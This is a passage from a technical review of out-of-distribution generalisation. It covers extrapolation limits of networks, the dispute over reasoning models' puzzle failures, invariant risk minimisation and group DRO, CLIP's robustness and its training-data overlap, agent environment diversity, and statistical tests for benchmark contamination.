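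In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) tested a version of the network trained without the human mistakes, so imitation of people cannot explain its errors. They kept the language from the human experiment, generated 100 new phrases to translate, and tried every assignment of words to colours for each phrase. The network translated 51 phrases correctly under every assignment, 24 under only some and 25 under none.

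Accuracy depended on the choice of colours, which should make no difference. The examples showed one word only on its own. On one phrase, accuracy was 62% when that word meant green and 16% when it meant yellow. Shuffling the examples raised these figures to 73% and 41%.

The network was trained on operations that produced between two and eight circles. It could not learn from examples to repeat a circle nine times, or even to leave it as a single circle. When Goodale and Mascarenhas trained a new network without any operations of length four, it could not reliably handle that length either, although it had practised on shorter and longer ones. They expect people would fill this gap easily, but nobody has yet given people these harder tests.

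Goodale and Mascarenhas also object that Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted an explanation of why minds are systematic, which good test scores would not provide. This is a fair point about the original argument, but for predicting where a network will fail, it matters less than the finding that the network began to fail almost exactly where its training ended.

### Why a longer problem can defeat a network

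A network can fit a simple curve on one range and fail beyond it. Many networks are built from units called ReLUs, so the functions they compute are made of straight pieces. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained one such network on $x^2$ for $x$ between −3 and 3. It followed the curve closely using many short pieces. Beyond 3, no training data made the function bend, so the last piece continued roughly along the line $6x - 9$. At $x = 6$ this line gives 27 instead of 36, and at $x = 30$ it gives 171 instead of 900.

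The same kind of network can learn $|x|$, which equals $x$ for positive numbers and $-x$ for negative ones, and extend it with almost no error. The function consists of two straight pieces, so continuing each one gives the right answer.

Addition has a rule that works at any length. Number the columns from the right, and let $a_i$ and $b_i$ be the two digits in column $i$ and $c_i$ the carry into it. The digit to write down and the next carry are

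$$s_i = (a_i + b_i + c_i) \bmod 10, \qquad c_{i+1} = \left\lfloor \frac{a_i + b_i + c_i}{10} \right\rfloor$$

Each column in the sum of two numbers has ten possibilities for each digit and two for the carry, so the rule for adding a column has 200 cases. A network that learned them and applied them to every column could add numbers of any length.

A network trained to add three-digit numbers could learn separate procedures for the units, tens and hundreds columns and still get every three-digit sum right. It would then have no procedure for the thousands column. Testing it on random three-digit sums could not show whether it had learned these separate procedures or a single one that works for any column.

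Carries cause a further problem because they can pass through more columns in longer numbers. A carry passes through three columns in $999 + 1$ and ten in $9{,}999{,}999{,}999 + 1$. If a transformer writes the answer from left to right, the first digit it writes may depend on every column. It has to compute that digit in a fixed number of layers, however long the numbers are.

Writing out the steps removes this difficulty. If the network starts with the units and records each carry, every step needs only one of the 200 cases, all of which can occur in three-digit training sums. But each extra step is another chance to make a mistake. If each column is right 99.9% of the time, independently of the others, a 20-digit sum is right 98% of the time but a 1,000-digit sum only 37% of the time.

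The network must also find the right digits at each step. A transformer usually relies on position encodings, numerical labels for each symbol's place in the input. If these count from the start of the input, the units digit's label changes with the length of the number, and long inputs use labels that the network never saw in training. Counting from the units digit of each number instead gives digits in matching columns the same label. Starting the count at a random value during training also exposes the network to higher labels. These changes make it easier to learn a rule that works for every column, but they do not guarantee that the network will learn it.

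### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

Large language models can write out their steps, and reasoning models are trained to do so at length before they answer. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested how much this helps, using four puzzles that they could enlarge without changing the rules.

| Puzzle | Task | Effect of size |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of $n$ disks to another peg, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | At least $2^n - 1$ moves |
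| Checker Jumping | Swap $n$ red and $n$ blue checkers on a line by sliding and jumping | At least $(n+1)^2 - 1$ moves |
| River Crossing | Ferry $n$ actors and their $n$ agents across a river, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless their own is there | More people to keep track of |
| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of blocks to match a goal | More blocks to move |

Shojaee and colleagues compared reasoning models with ordinary counterparts, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, and ran each model 25 times at each puzzle size. On small puzzles the ordinary models did as well or better. On medium ones the reasoning models were ahead, and on large ones both fell to zero accuracy. Near that point the reasoning models began to write less, although they were well below their output limit. The researchers concluded that these models had not developed general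 problem-solving abilities for planning.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the design of the tests caused much of the apparent collapse. The clearest error is in River Crossing, which has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three. Shojaee and colleagues counted failures on these impossible versions against the models. Those results don't measure reasoning and should be dropped, but the error doesn't affect the other three puzzles.

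Lawsen's second objection is that solutions to the largest puzzles are too long for most of the models to write out. Most had 64,000 tokens (pieces of text) available. At about ten tokens per move, a 12-disk Tower of Hanoi takes around 41,000 tokens, which fits within that limit, but a 13-disk one takes around 82,000. Lawsen acknowledges that most models failed before they reached nine disks, where a full solution needs only about 5,000 tokens. Lawsen says they chose to stop, and quotes a model that broke off its list of moves to keep the answer short. That may explain some of the failures, but one quotation isn't enough to show how many.

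Lawsen also asked several models to write a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, and reports very high accuracy, though from too few trials for a firm statistical conclusion. This suggests that the models had learned the method, but the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise, so they could have reproduced the program from their training data. Shojaee and colleagues also measured a different ability, which was carrying out hundreds of steps without a mistake.

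The same disagreement applies to an earlier argument. According to Lawsen, *Faith and Fate* (Dziri et al., 2023) presents the build-up of small errors as a basic limit on language models. If a model gets each token right with probability $p$, it gets all $T$ tokens right with probability $p^T$. For 10,000 tokens, this is 37% when $p$ is 99.99% and less than 0.005% when $p$ is 99.9%. The calculation assumes that the model never corrects a mistake or finds a shorter way to give the answer. It also shows how much a small improvement in accuracy per token can extend the length of problem a model can solve.

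Shojaee and colleagues tested models released by early 2025, so the problem sizes at which those models failed do not show what models can do in late 2026.

### Does a network need to represent the rule exactly?

Rocha and colleagues explain these failures by arguing that a model generalises beyond its training data only when the operation it performs has the same structure as the process that produced the data. On this view, the network trained on $|x|$ succeeded because it could represent the function exactly, while the one trained on $x^2$ failed because it could only approximate the function. The training data must also reveal the whole rule. A ReLU network can represent a zigzag line with fifty teeth, but it cannot learn the other 47 from training data that contains only three.

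Their account also explains why chains of steps are fragile. Suppose step $k$ adds an error of at most $\varepsilon_k$, and step $j$ multiplies any error it receives by at most $L_j$. After $n$ steps the total error is at most

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} \varepsilon_k \prod_{j=k+1}^{n} L_j$$

If each step doubles the error it receives and adds 0.0001 of its own, the bound on the total error after 20 steps is about 105. The total error stays at zero over any number of steps if every step is exact.

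Rocha and colleagues tested a set of neural networks on the function $\sin(x^2 + y^2)$, whose values always lie between −1 and 1. On a group of test points far from the training data, the networks had an average error of 4.43. A program that searched through possible formulas found the exact one, with practically zero error. But the researchers had included the sine function among its building blocks, and without it the program returned a wrong formula. They argue more generally that most exactness in current systems comes from structure that people put there. The position encodings described above are an example, because the designer supplies the knowledge that columns should line up.

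Some of the evidence fits this criterion less easily. In SCAN, accuracy on "jump" rose steadily as training covered more combinations, and accuracy on random splits rose from about 5% to 93% when training included 4% of the commands instead of 1%. Lake and Baroni's later method nearly eliminated errors on "jump" without changing the type of network. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* reports that compositional generalisation can also appear in language models trained on large bodies of text, and mentions the suggestion that predicting the next word at a large enough scale is itself a kind of practice at learning from examples. However, Goodale and Mascarenhas note that GPT-4 scored only 58% on Lake and Baroni's task, so the ability was incomplete in at least one earlier model.

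Rocha and colleagues could accept all of these results, because they do not count high accuracy as evidence of exactness. They say that their criterion is not a theorem and would be refuted by, among other things, a fitted model that stays exactly right under shifts chosen to break it. That standard is so demanding that the criterion is little guide to how useful a good approximation can be. Delétang and colleagues, whom they cite, provide stronger support for the criterion. Across more than 20,000 trained models, the type of architecture predicted which would generalise, and no amount of extra data or training helped some of them.

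Column addition suggests how both sides could be partly right. A network that has learned all 200 combinations of two digits and a carry has already covered every step of any sum, however long. It can also round its output to the nearest digit, which removes small errors before they build up. Broad training can therefore substitute for exact representation of the individual steps, as long as there are few enough kinds of step to cover. Tracking position and stopping at the right point are harder to cover, because they depend on the length of the problem.

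## Which kinds of training make networks transfer better?

Researchers have tried to make networks transfer better by changing the training objective and by changing the training data. Changing the objective produced methods supported by proofs, but most of the measured gains so far have come from changing the data.

### Invariant risk minimisation

Ordinary training (ERM) pools all the examples, which discards the information about where each came from. Arjovsky and colleagues designed invariant risk minimisation (IRM) to use that information. Suppose cows stand on grass in 80% of the pictures from one country and 90% of those from another. Grass is a strong clue in both countries, but its strength varies, which suggests it may fail elsewhere.

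Their simplest example has one input $X_1$ that causes the answer $Y$ and another, $X_2$, that is an effect of it:

$$X_1 \sim N(0, \sigma^2), \qquad Y = X_1 + N(0, \sigma^2), \qquad X_2 = Y + N(0, 1)$$

The best prediction from both inputs is

$$\hat{Y} = \frac{1}{\sigma^2+1}X_1 + \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+1}X_2$$

In an environment with $\sigma^2 = 10$, the weights are 0.09 on $X_1$ and 0.91 on $X_2$, and with $\sigma^2 = 20$ they are 0.05 and 0.95. The best prediction from $X_1$ alone has a weight of 1 in both environments. If a new environment fixes $X_2$ at a million, the predictor that uses both inputs is wrong by more than 900,000, while the one that uses only $X_1$ works as before.

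For a network, IRM separates a representation $\Phi$, which turns inputs into features, from a classifier $w$ that uses those features. It minimises the total error over the training environments $e$, on condition that the same $w$ is the best possible classifier in each of them:

$$\min_{\Phi, w} \sum_{e} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar{w}} R^e(\bar{w} \circ \Phi) \ \text{for every } e$$

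This is hard to solve directly, because every condition contains an optimisation of its own. The practical version, IRMv1, multiplies the network's output by a number $w$ fixed at 1 and adds a penalty if changing $w$ slightly would reduce the error in any environment:

$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e} \Big[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda\, \big\|\nabla_{w|w=1}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi)\big\|^2 \Big]$$

In Colored MNIST, a network that relies on colour with 85% confidence is too confident in the training environment where colour is right 80% of the time and not confident enough in the one where it is right 90% of the time, so IRMv1 penalises it in both. The shape classifier incurs no penalty because shape is equally reliable in each environment. With cross-entropy loss, the IRMv1 objective is lower for the shape classifier than for this colour classifier once $\lambda$ exceeds about 19. Arjovsky and colleagues' IRM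 network reached 66.9% accuracy in the test environment, compared with 17.1% for ordinary training.

Arjovsky and colleagues proved their guarantee only for linear representations. If the inputs have $d$ dimensions and the representation keeps $r$ of them, the theorem requires more than $d - r + d/r$ sufficiently different environments. For $d = 100$ and $r = 50$, that means more than 52. In their experiments, two environments were often enough, but they could not prove a similar result for nonlinear networks.

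Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) proved in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* that invariant risk minimization (IRM) can fail. In their linear model, IRM can select a predictor that uses shortcuts unless there are more environments than shortcut features. In the nonlinear case, they constructed a predictor that nearly satisfies IRM's objective but behaves like an ordinary empirical risk minimization (ERM) classifier on almost all test inputs once the shift is large enough.

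### Group distributionally robust optimisation

Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, took a different approach, which is to minimise the error of whichever group does worst:

$$\min_{f} \max_{g} R_g(f)$$

The groups $g$ are known parts of the training data, such as waterbirds photographed on land. Ordinary training can neglect a small group because the group contributes little to the average loss. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) gives a group more weight while its error is high.

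Minimising the worst group's error only helps if the shortcut fails for at least one group. Arjovsky and colleagues proved, under technical conditions, that a solution to this problem is also a stationary point of ordinary training with some fixed weighting of the groups. If the shortcut reduces error under every weighting, the method will keep it. In Colored MNIST, colour predicts the wrong label for at most 20% of images in either training environment, and shape does so for 25%, so minimising the worse of the two errors still favours colour. If the groups are instead images whose colour agrees with the label and images whose colour disagrees, colour is wrong on the whole second group, and the method favours shape. Whoever defines the groups therefore has to suspect the shortcut already.

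Memorisation causes a second failure, because it brings the training loss of every group close to zero and leaves group DRO with nothing to improve. Sagawa and colleagues solved this by regularising much more strongly than usual or by stopping training early. Accuracy on the worst group was then 10 to 40 percentage points higher than with ordinary training on two image tasks and one language task, while average accuracy stayed high.

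### What DomainBed found

Papers on domain generalisation used to compare new methods with lightly tuned versions of ERM. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a test-bed that gives every method the same network, datasets and number of attempts at finding good settings. The table shows average accuracy on domains left out of training, with settings chosen using only the training domains. The CORAL method makes the statistics of a network's features similar across domains.

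| Method | Colored MNIST | Average of seven datasets |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 51.5% | 66.6% |
| IRM | 52.0% | 65.4% |
| Group DRO | 52.1% | 64.8% |
| CORAL | 51.5% | 67.5% |

No method beat ERM by as much as one point on average, and IRM had almost no advantage even on Colored MNIST. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose the settings by accuracy on the test domain instead, IRM scored 67.7% on Colored MNIST and ERM 57.8%. (DomainBed leaves out each of the three colour environments in turn, so these figures aren't comparable with the 66.9% above.) IRM can therefore find the shape classifier, but accuracy on the training domains doesn't favour the settings that do so, because a colour classifier scores higher there.

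*SWAD* (Cha, Chun and colleagues, 2021) averaged a network's weights over many steps of ordinary training, without using domain labels. On five of the DomainBed datasets, this raised accuracy by an average of 1.6 points over the best earlier methods.

Group DRO was built for changes in the proportions of familiar groups, whereas DomainBed holds out whole domains. On the online comments in WILDS, group DRO raised accuracy on the worst group from 56% to 70%. But Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) showed in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* that giving groups or classes equal weight does about as well as more complicated methods. So knowing which groups matter seems to help more than the choice of algorithm.

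### CLIP and the case for data

CLIP, a model not designed around any of these objectives, produced a much larger gain. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million captioned images from the web. One network encodes images and another encodes text, and training makes each image's code similar to that of its own caption and unlike those of other captions. To classify a photograph without further training, CLIP compares it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest.

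Radford and colleagues compared CLIP with a ResNet-101 that had the same accuracy on ImageNet.

| Test | ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet | Zero-shot CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% |
| ImageNetV2 | 64.3% | 70.1% |
| ObjectNet | 32.6% | 72.3% |
| ImageNet-R (paintings, cartoons and other renditions) | 37.7% | 88.9% |
| ImageNet Sketch | 25.2% | 60.2% |
| ImageNet-A | 2.7% | 77.1% |

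The ImageNet-A result exaggerates the difference because of how its makers chose the photographs, but the gains on the other tests are still far larger than the one or two points typical of earlier exceptions to accuracy on the line. These tests are outside ImageNet's distribution, but a web collection of this size contains many sketches and cartoons, and may contain some of the test images.

CLIP differed from earlier networks in several ways at once. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang and colleagues (2022) set out to separate the effects of the size of the training set, the kind of images in it, the use of language in training and in testing, and the loss function that compares images with captions.

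To isolate the effect of language, researchers recovered the original Flickr text for about 460,000 ImageNet photographs and trained CLIP-style models on those pairs. On shifted data, these models were about as accurate as ordinary classifiers with the same ImageNet accuracy, so captions and the contrastive loss had added almost no robustness. Networks trained without language supervision on a broader collection of web photographs gained about as much robustness as CLIP models trained on the same collection. Size alone can't explain the gain either, because training on a random part of a dataset leaves effective robustness unchanged. That leaves the range of images as the main cause.

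Adding sources of training data doesn't always make a model more robust. Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Quality Not Quantity*, trained CLIP models on six web collections and found that each collection gave robustness to different shifts. Models trained on a mix of two collections were generally more robust than those trained on the worse collection alone, but less robust than those trained on the better one.

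### How fine-tuning can lose robustness

Radford and colleagues fitted a new linear classifier to CLIP's features using ImageNet's training set. This raised ImageNet accuracy from 76.2% to 85.4% but slightly lowered average accuracy on the shifted tests. Updating all the weights can lower accuracy on shifted data more than training only a linear classifier, known as a linear probe. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) found that, across ten shifts, full fine-tuning was about two points more accurate than a linear probe on in-distribution data and seven points less accurate on out-of-distribution data.

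A model with three weights shows why. It predicts $v(b_1x_1 + b_2x_2)$. Pretraining has found the right features, $b_1 = b_2 = 1$, and the new output weight $v$ starts at 0. The right answer is $x_1 + x_2$, but every fine-tuning example has $x_2 = 0$. A linear probe changes only $v$, which rises to 1, and the model is then right on all inputs.

Full fine-tuning changes $v$ and $b_1$ together until $vb_1 = 1$. With small steps, it stops at $v \approx 0.79$ and $b_1 \approx 1.27$. The examples don't affect $b_2$, so it is still 1. For an input with $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 1$, the model now predicts 0.79 instead of 1, because the output weight $v$ has adapted to a feature that changed for familiar inputs but not for unfamiliar ones.

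Kumar and colleagues therefore propose training the output layer first and only then updating the whole network, so that the error is already small when the features start to change. This method scored about ten points higher than ordinary fine-tuning on OOD data and one point higher on ID data.

Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, fine-tune in the normal way and then average the old and new weights:

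$$\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{zero-shot}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{fine-tuned}}$$

Weight averaging improved accuracy by four to six percentage points over earlier work on five distribution shifts related to ImageNet, and raised accuracy on ImageNet itself by 1.6 points. The average is a single network, so running it takes no extra computation.

### Diversity of training environments for agents

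Developers can get more training data for an agent that acts through software tools by collecting more attempts at the same tasks, adding tasks under the same rules, or adding environments with different rules. In *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026) define an environment by its rules, which cover what actions are available, how the world responds, what the agent observes and what feedback it gets. They argue that only adding environments with different rules prepares an agent for unfamiliar rules, but their position paper does not test this claim.

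Seth, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested the second kind of diversity in *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning*. They built Banyan, a grid world in which an agent combines and transforms objects to make a target object. They could separately vary the map, the objects and the structure of the recipe, while the rules for combining objects stayed the same. After training on one set of tasks, the agent moved to a set it had not seen, such as 10,000 new maps. The transfer gap is its success rate at the start of the new set minus its success rate at the end of the old one.

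Increasing any of the three kinds of variety brought the gap closer to zero for two learning algorithms. In a second domain, where the agent pushes objects by bumping into them, increasing the number of task recipes from one to 1,000 reduced the drop from about 95 points to about 50.

When training continued through ten successive sets of tasks, agents given more diverse sets did worse on the last one. With 16 maps and 16 recipe structures per set, success at the end of each set rose from about 69% on the first to 94% on the tenth. With 256 of each, it levelled off at about 81%. These agents kept improving on the first set, from 77% to 93%, without practising it again. Seth and colleagues suggest that they went on learning what all the tasks had in common but adapted less to each new set. Success still levelled off with larger networks and with three methods designed for continual learning.

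*Agent-World* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) increased the number of environments used to train a language-model agent. The environments consist of databases gathered from the web and working tools for reading and changing them. As the number of training environments rose from 0 to 1,978, the average score on parts of three outside benchmarks rose from 18.4% to 38.5%. The gains were large up to 500 environments and smaller after that.

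This is weaker evidence for diversity than it looks. The score at zero environments is that of the original Qwen3-8B model, before any of the project's training. That training began with fine-tuning on 40,000 examples of a stronger model's behaviour, which may account for part of the rise. Web search, one of the four test areas, also accounts for half of the average gain, with its score rising from 7% to 47%.

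### New worlds or variants of known ones?

The number of environments can also be misleading, because a generator can produce hundreds of versions of one program. In *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) distinguish new worlds, such as another code repository, app or website, from structural variants of a known world, which might have different tools or report test results in another format. They kept the computing budget constant, used 64 environments in total, and varied only the mix of new worlds and variants.

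| Worlds × variants of each | Fixing software | Using apps | Using websites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 64 | 18.0% | 28.1% | 24.0% |
| 2 × 32 | 22.4% | 32.8% | 28.5% |
| 4 × 16 | 25.2% | 35.6% | 31.3% |
| 8 × 8 | 26.1% | 36.5% | – |

Replacing variants with new worlds helped at every step, although by less each time. To compare kinds of data, He and colleagues define a loss $L = -\log(\text{success rate})$ and fit

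$$L = K D^{-\alpha} + L_\infty$$

where $D$ is the amount of one kind of data and $L_\infty$ is the loss that no amount of it removes. The exponent $\alpha$ was 0.44 for worlds, 0.28 for structural variants, 0.24 to 0.27 for tasks and about 0.11 for repeated attempts. Doubling the number of worlds therefore removes about 26% of the reducible loss, and doubling the number of attempts only about 7%. Changing just the content of an environment, such as its starting data, did even less, with an exponent of 0.07.

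The exponent for worlds is estimated from at most 11 repositories, so extrapolating it to hundreds would be risky. He and colleagues also estimate that new worlds stop being the best purchase above roughly $40 each, and that a repository with working tests probably costs more.

These agent studies held out quite different things:

| Test | New to the agent | Already familiar |
|---|---|---|
| Banyan | Maps, objects or recipe structures | The actions, the rules for combining objects and the generator |
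| Outside benchmarks in *Agent-World* | The benchmark tasks, which other groups wrote | Possibly some of the tools, since the main text reports no check for overlap |
| Fixing software, He and colleagues | All 12 repositories | The kind of task |
| Using apps, He and colleagues | At least one app in every challenge task | The other apps |
| Using websites, He and colleagues | The tasks | All five websites |

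He et al. label the website results "held-out-world" in one table, but their description of the data shows that the test reuses the training sites. The software test is the strongest of the five, because it includes no repositories used in the reinforcement learning stage. However, its repositories are public projects, so their code may have been in the language model's pretraining data.

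## How can we tell whether a test is new to a model trained on the web?

Researchers often cannot tell whether a test was in the training data of a model trained on the web. This is true of He and colleagues' software test, which uses public repositories. Researchers can search all 1.3 million ImageNet training images for copies of a test picture, but OpenAI has not released CLIP's training images, and companies rarely publish the training data of their largest models. The training data can be unclear even for models that anyone can download. For *OODBench*, Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 models that process images and text. They could not establish whether several families, including Qwen2-VL and Gemma 3, had been trained on COCO, a standard collection of labelled photographs.

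Even with full access to the training data, we would still have to decide what counts as having seen a test question such as "Mia buys 3 boxes of 12 eggs and breaks 5. How many are left?"

| Closest match in training | Example | What a right answer might show |
|---|---|---|
| The exact item | This question with its answer, 31 | Recall and nothing more |
| A near copy | Tom buys 4 boxes of 10 pens and loses 3 | The model can adapt a remembered solution |
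| The format | Thousands of other short shopping sums | The model can handle a familiar kind of quiz |
| Only the underlying skill | Arithmetic lessons and ordinary stories | The model can apply arithmetic in an unfamiliar setting |

Contamination means that the training data contains test items or near copies of them. Training a model on the test's format is not contamination, and developers may do it openly, for instance by using home-made games in the style of the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. But it limits what we can conclude from a good score.

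### Similar pictures and familiar styles

CLIP recognises sketches better than networks trained on ImageNet do, possibly because its training data included copies or near copies of the test images. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, checked this with LAION-400M, a public web collection used to train open versions of CLIP. They found near duplicates of 3.1% of the ImageNet-Sketch test images in LAION-400M, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set.

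A CLIP model trained on LAION was more accurate on sketches that resembled its training images. It classified 35% of sketches correctly when they had no close match in the training data, and up to 69% when they had a duplicate there. The matches may not have caused the difference, because a typical sketch of a common object is both easier to recognise and more likely to have a close match. The model also misclassified some sketches that had duplicates in its training data.

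To test for cause, the researchers removed the similar images and trained CLIP again. For each test sketch $t$, they found its highest similarity to any ImageNet training image, $s(t)$, measured by how closely another CLIP model's internal codes for the two pictures matched. They then deleted every LAION image $x$ for which

$$\mathrm{sim}(t, x) > s(t)$$

The procedure removed 8.3 million of about 201 million images, leaving the sketches no closer to CLIP's training data than to ImageNet's. The researchers had added ImageNet's training images to LAION so that both collections contained the same closest matches. CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. A network trained only on ImageNet, with the same ImageNet accuracy as CLIP, would be expected to score about 14%. Near copies therefore explained only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

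But deleting the pictures most like a test sketch of a dog leaves sketches of cats, cartoons of dogs and less similar sketches of dogs. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, removed the whole style. They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as natural photographs, renditions (such as sketches, paintings and cartoons) or ambiguous, and used part of this set to train classifiers that sorted the rest. They set the classifiers so that 98% of the accepted images were sorted correctly, which meant leaving out many less certain ones. At least 6.4% of the images that survived the 2023 pruning were renditions.

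They then trained CLIP models on 57 million images each, with different mixtures of the two styles. They also removed misplaced images from the test sets, because in several tests meant to contain only one style, at least 5% of the images were in the other.

| Training images | Accuracy on natural photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random selection from LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |
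| 44 million natural photographs, 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

Accuracy on renditions more than halved when the training data contained only natural photographs. Discarding the ambiguous images can't explain this, because the mixture in the last row also excluded them. The relative drop in accuracy was similar for datasets of 4 million to 57 million images.

Together, the two experiments show that CLIP needed plenty of pictures in the same broad style as the test sketches, but not near copies of them. Fang and colleagues had found that the range of CLIP's training images made it robust, and these experiments indicate that much of that benefit came from including the kind of image used in the test.

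Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that web-scale training creates an illusion of OOD generalisation. That is a fair description of most of the gain on renditions, but an accuracy of 17.8% is still well above guessing, and models that started with more photographs needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy. The model trained only on photographs was also as robust as ordinary CLIP to changes among photographs, such as unusual viewpoints. But nobody removed unusual viewpoints from its training data, so we can't tell whether the model generalised to them or had seen similar images in training, as the experiment could for sketches.

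### How often a concept appeared

Another approach is to count how often each tested concept appears in the training data. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, collected 4,029 concepts from 27 tests and searched for them in five public training sets. They counted an image only if its caption mentioned the concept and an automatic tagger detected it in the picture. They compared these counts with the performance of ten CLIP models and 24 text-to-image models.

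Performance rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the count:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx a + b\,\log_{10}(\text{number of training examples})$$

If $b$ is 10 percentage points and a model recognises a concept 40% of the time after 1,000 examples, it would need another 9,000 examples to reach 50% and another 90,000 after that to reach 60%. Over two-thirds of the concepts were very rare relative to the size of the datasets, so for most concepts the web supplies few of the examples needed for such gains.

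The pattern held when Udandarao and colleagues removed the 50 million training images most similar to the tests, so near copies don't fully account for it. It also held for models trained entirely on synthetic images. The team then built a test of about 130,000 images covering 290 of the rarest concepts, including eggnog and the wormsnake. All 40 CLIP models they tried did worse on it than on ImageNet, by up to 20 points, although the gap was smaller for larger models.

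These results undermine the usual reading of "zero-shot" for CLIP. The term often means only that the model received no labelled examples set aside for the task. The results are weaker evidence about why accuracy varies, because rare concepts may also be harder to recognise. For example, a rare bird may closely resemble several more common species. The researchers also did not retrain models with more or fewer pictures of one concept while keeping everything else fixed.

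### A statistical test of overlap

Lin and colleagues tried to show statistically that their benchmark, OODBench, was new to existing models. It tests whether a model can tell if a photograph contains a given object, such as a car. They picked photograph-object pairs that CLIP or another model, BLIP-2, matched poorly, often because the object was in the background or had an unusual form. The harder part contains pairs that both models matched poorly.

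Part of the benchmark comes from COCO's validation photographs, which most of the models had not trained on. Checking those images for copies would therefore give a misleading overlap of zero. The researchers instead applied the same selection rules to COCO's training photographs and, for each model $m$, calculated

$$r_m = \frac{\text{pairs whose object appears in the model's training text for that photograph}}{\text{all selected pairs}}$$

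They counted the data as out of distribution for a model if the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval for $r_m$ was no more than 5%. Of the 50 models with sufficiently detailed training records, 49 met this threshold, and 27 met a stricter threshold of 2%. They inferred with 95% confidence that the data would be out of distribution for at least 89% of comparable models at the 5% threshold and at least 39% at the 2% threshold.

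That inference treats the models as independent draws from a population, but they include seven sizes of InternVL2.5 and six of InternVL2, which probably share much of their training data. The definition of "new" is also unusual. All 50 models had trained on COCO, so a model could have trained on the same photograph and still pass, as long as no caption or question about it mentioned the object. It could also have learned the object from millions of other pictures. The test is therefore evidence that particular objects in particular photographs went unmentioned in training, not that the models had never trained on such images.

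For models whose training data was secret, Lin and colleagues had to rely on the drop in score. GPT-4o was right on 92.0% of ordinary pairs and 65.1% of the harder ones. This drop cannot show that the harder pairs were absent from its training data, because the selection favoured pairs that were difficult for other models, and difficult pictures would lower the score even if GPT-4o had trained on them.

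### Rewriting the questions

When the training data are secret, researchers can write new questions and see whether a model scores lower on them than on the old ones. In an early example, *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) created GSM1k, a set of 1,205 problems similar to those in GSM8K, a public collection of grade-school arithmetic problems. People wrote the new problems without help from a language model, and the researchers matched the two sets on features such as the number of steps and how often people solved the problems.

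Some models scored up to about eight points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, and several model families showed a consistent drop. The leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Models that gave the text of GSM8K a higher probability tended to have larger drops, which suggests that they had partly memorised it. But the relationship was loose, and even the models with the largest drops could solve many of the new problems in GSM1k.

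Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) changed existing questions instead. For *GSM-Symbolic*, they turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. Most of the models scored lower on average than on the original questions, and their scores varied across the 50 sets. Mirzadeh and colleagues took this as evidence that the models were matching patterns rather than reasoning.

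Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards More Rigorous Evaluations of Language Models*, objected that chance alone would produce much of this variation. A model with an 80% chance of solving each of 100 problems has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{100}} = 4 \text{ percentage points}$$

Across 50 such sets, the best and worst scores would typically differ by about 18 points, or less if some problems are much easier for the model than others. The ranges of 12 or 15 points that Mirzadeh and colleagues reported for some models are therefore not surprising. The lower averages are better evidence, but each model's original score came from only 100 questions, so a fall of two or three points could easily be chance. A consistent fall across many models is stronger evidence, although they all answered the same 100 originals, and new numbers can make the arithmetic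 harder.

The stronger models' scores changed little. GPT-4o's average on the rewritten problems was within a point of its GSM8K score. Adding an irrelevant detail to the problems lowered scores far more, by up to 65 points for the worst model and by 17.5 points for o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. These drops show a weakness but not necessarily contamination, because the extra detail changes the task as well as the wording. The models tested date from 2024, and the comparison can reveal little about a newer model that gets almost every problem right in both forms.

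### What a seven-point drop can mean

Suppose a model answers 92% of 500 public questions correctly and 85% of 500 new ones written to match. The difference is seven points. If the questions are independent, its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.92 \times 0.08}{500} + \frac{0.85 \times 0.15}{500}} = 0.020$$

and a 95% confidence interval is $7 \pm 1.96 \times 2.0$, or from about 3.1 to 10.9 points. Sampling error alone is an unlikely explanation.

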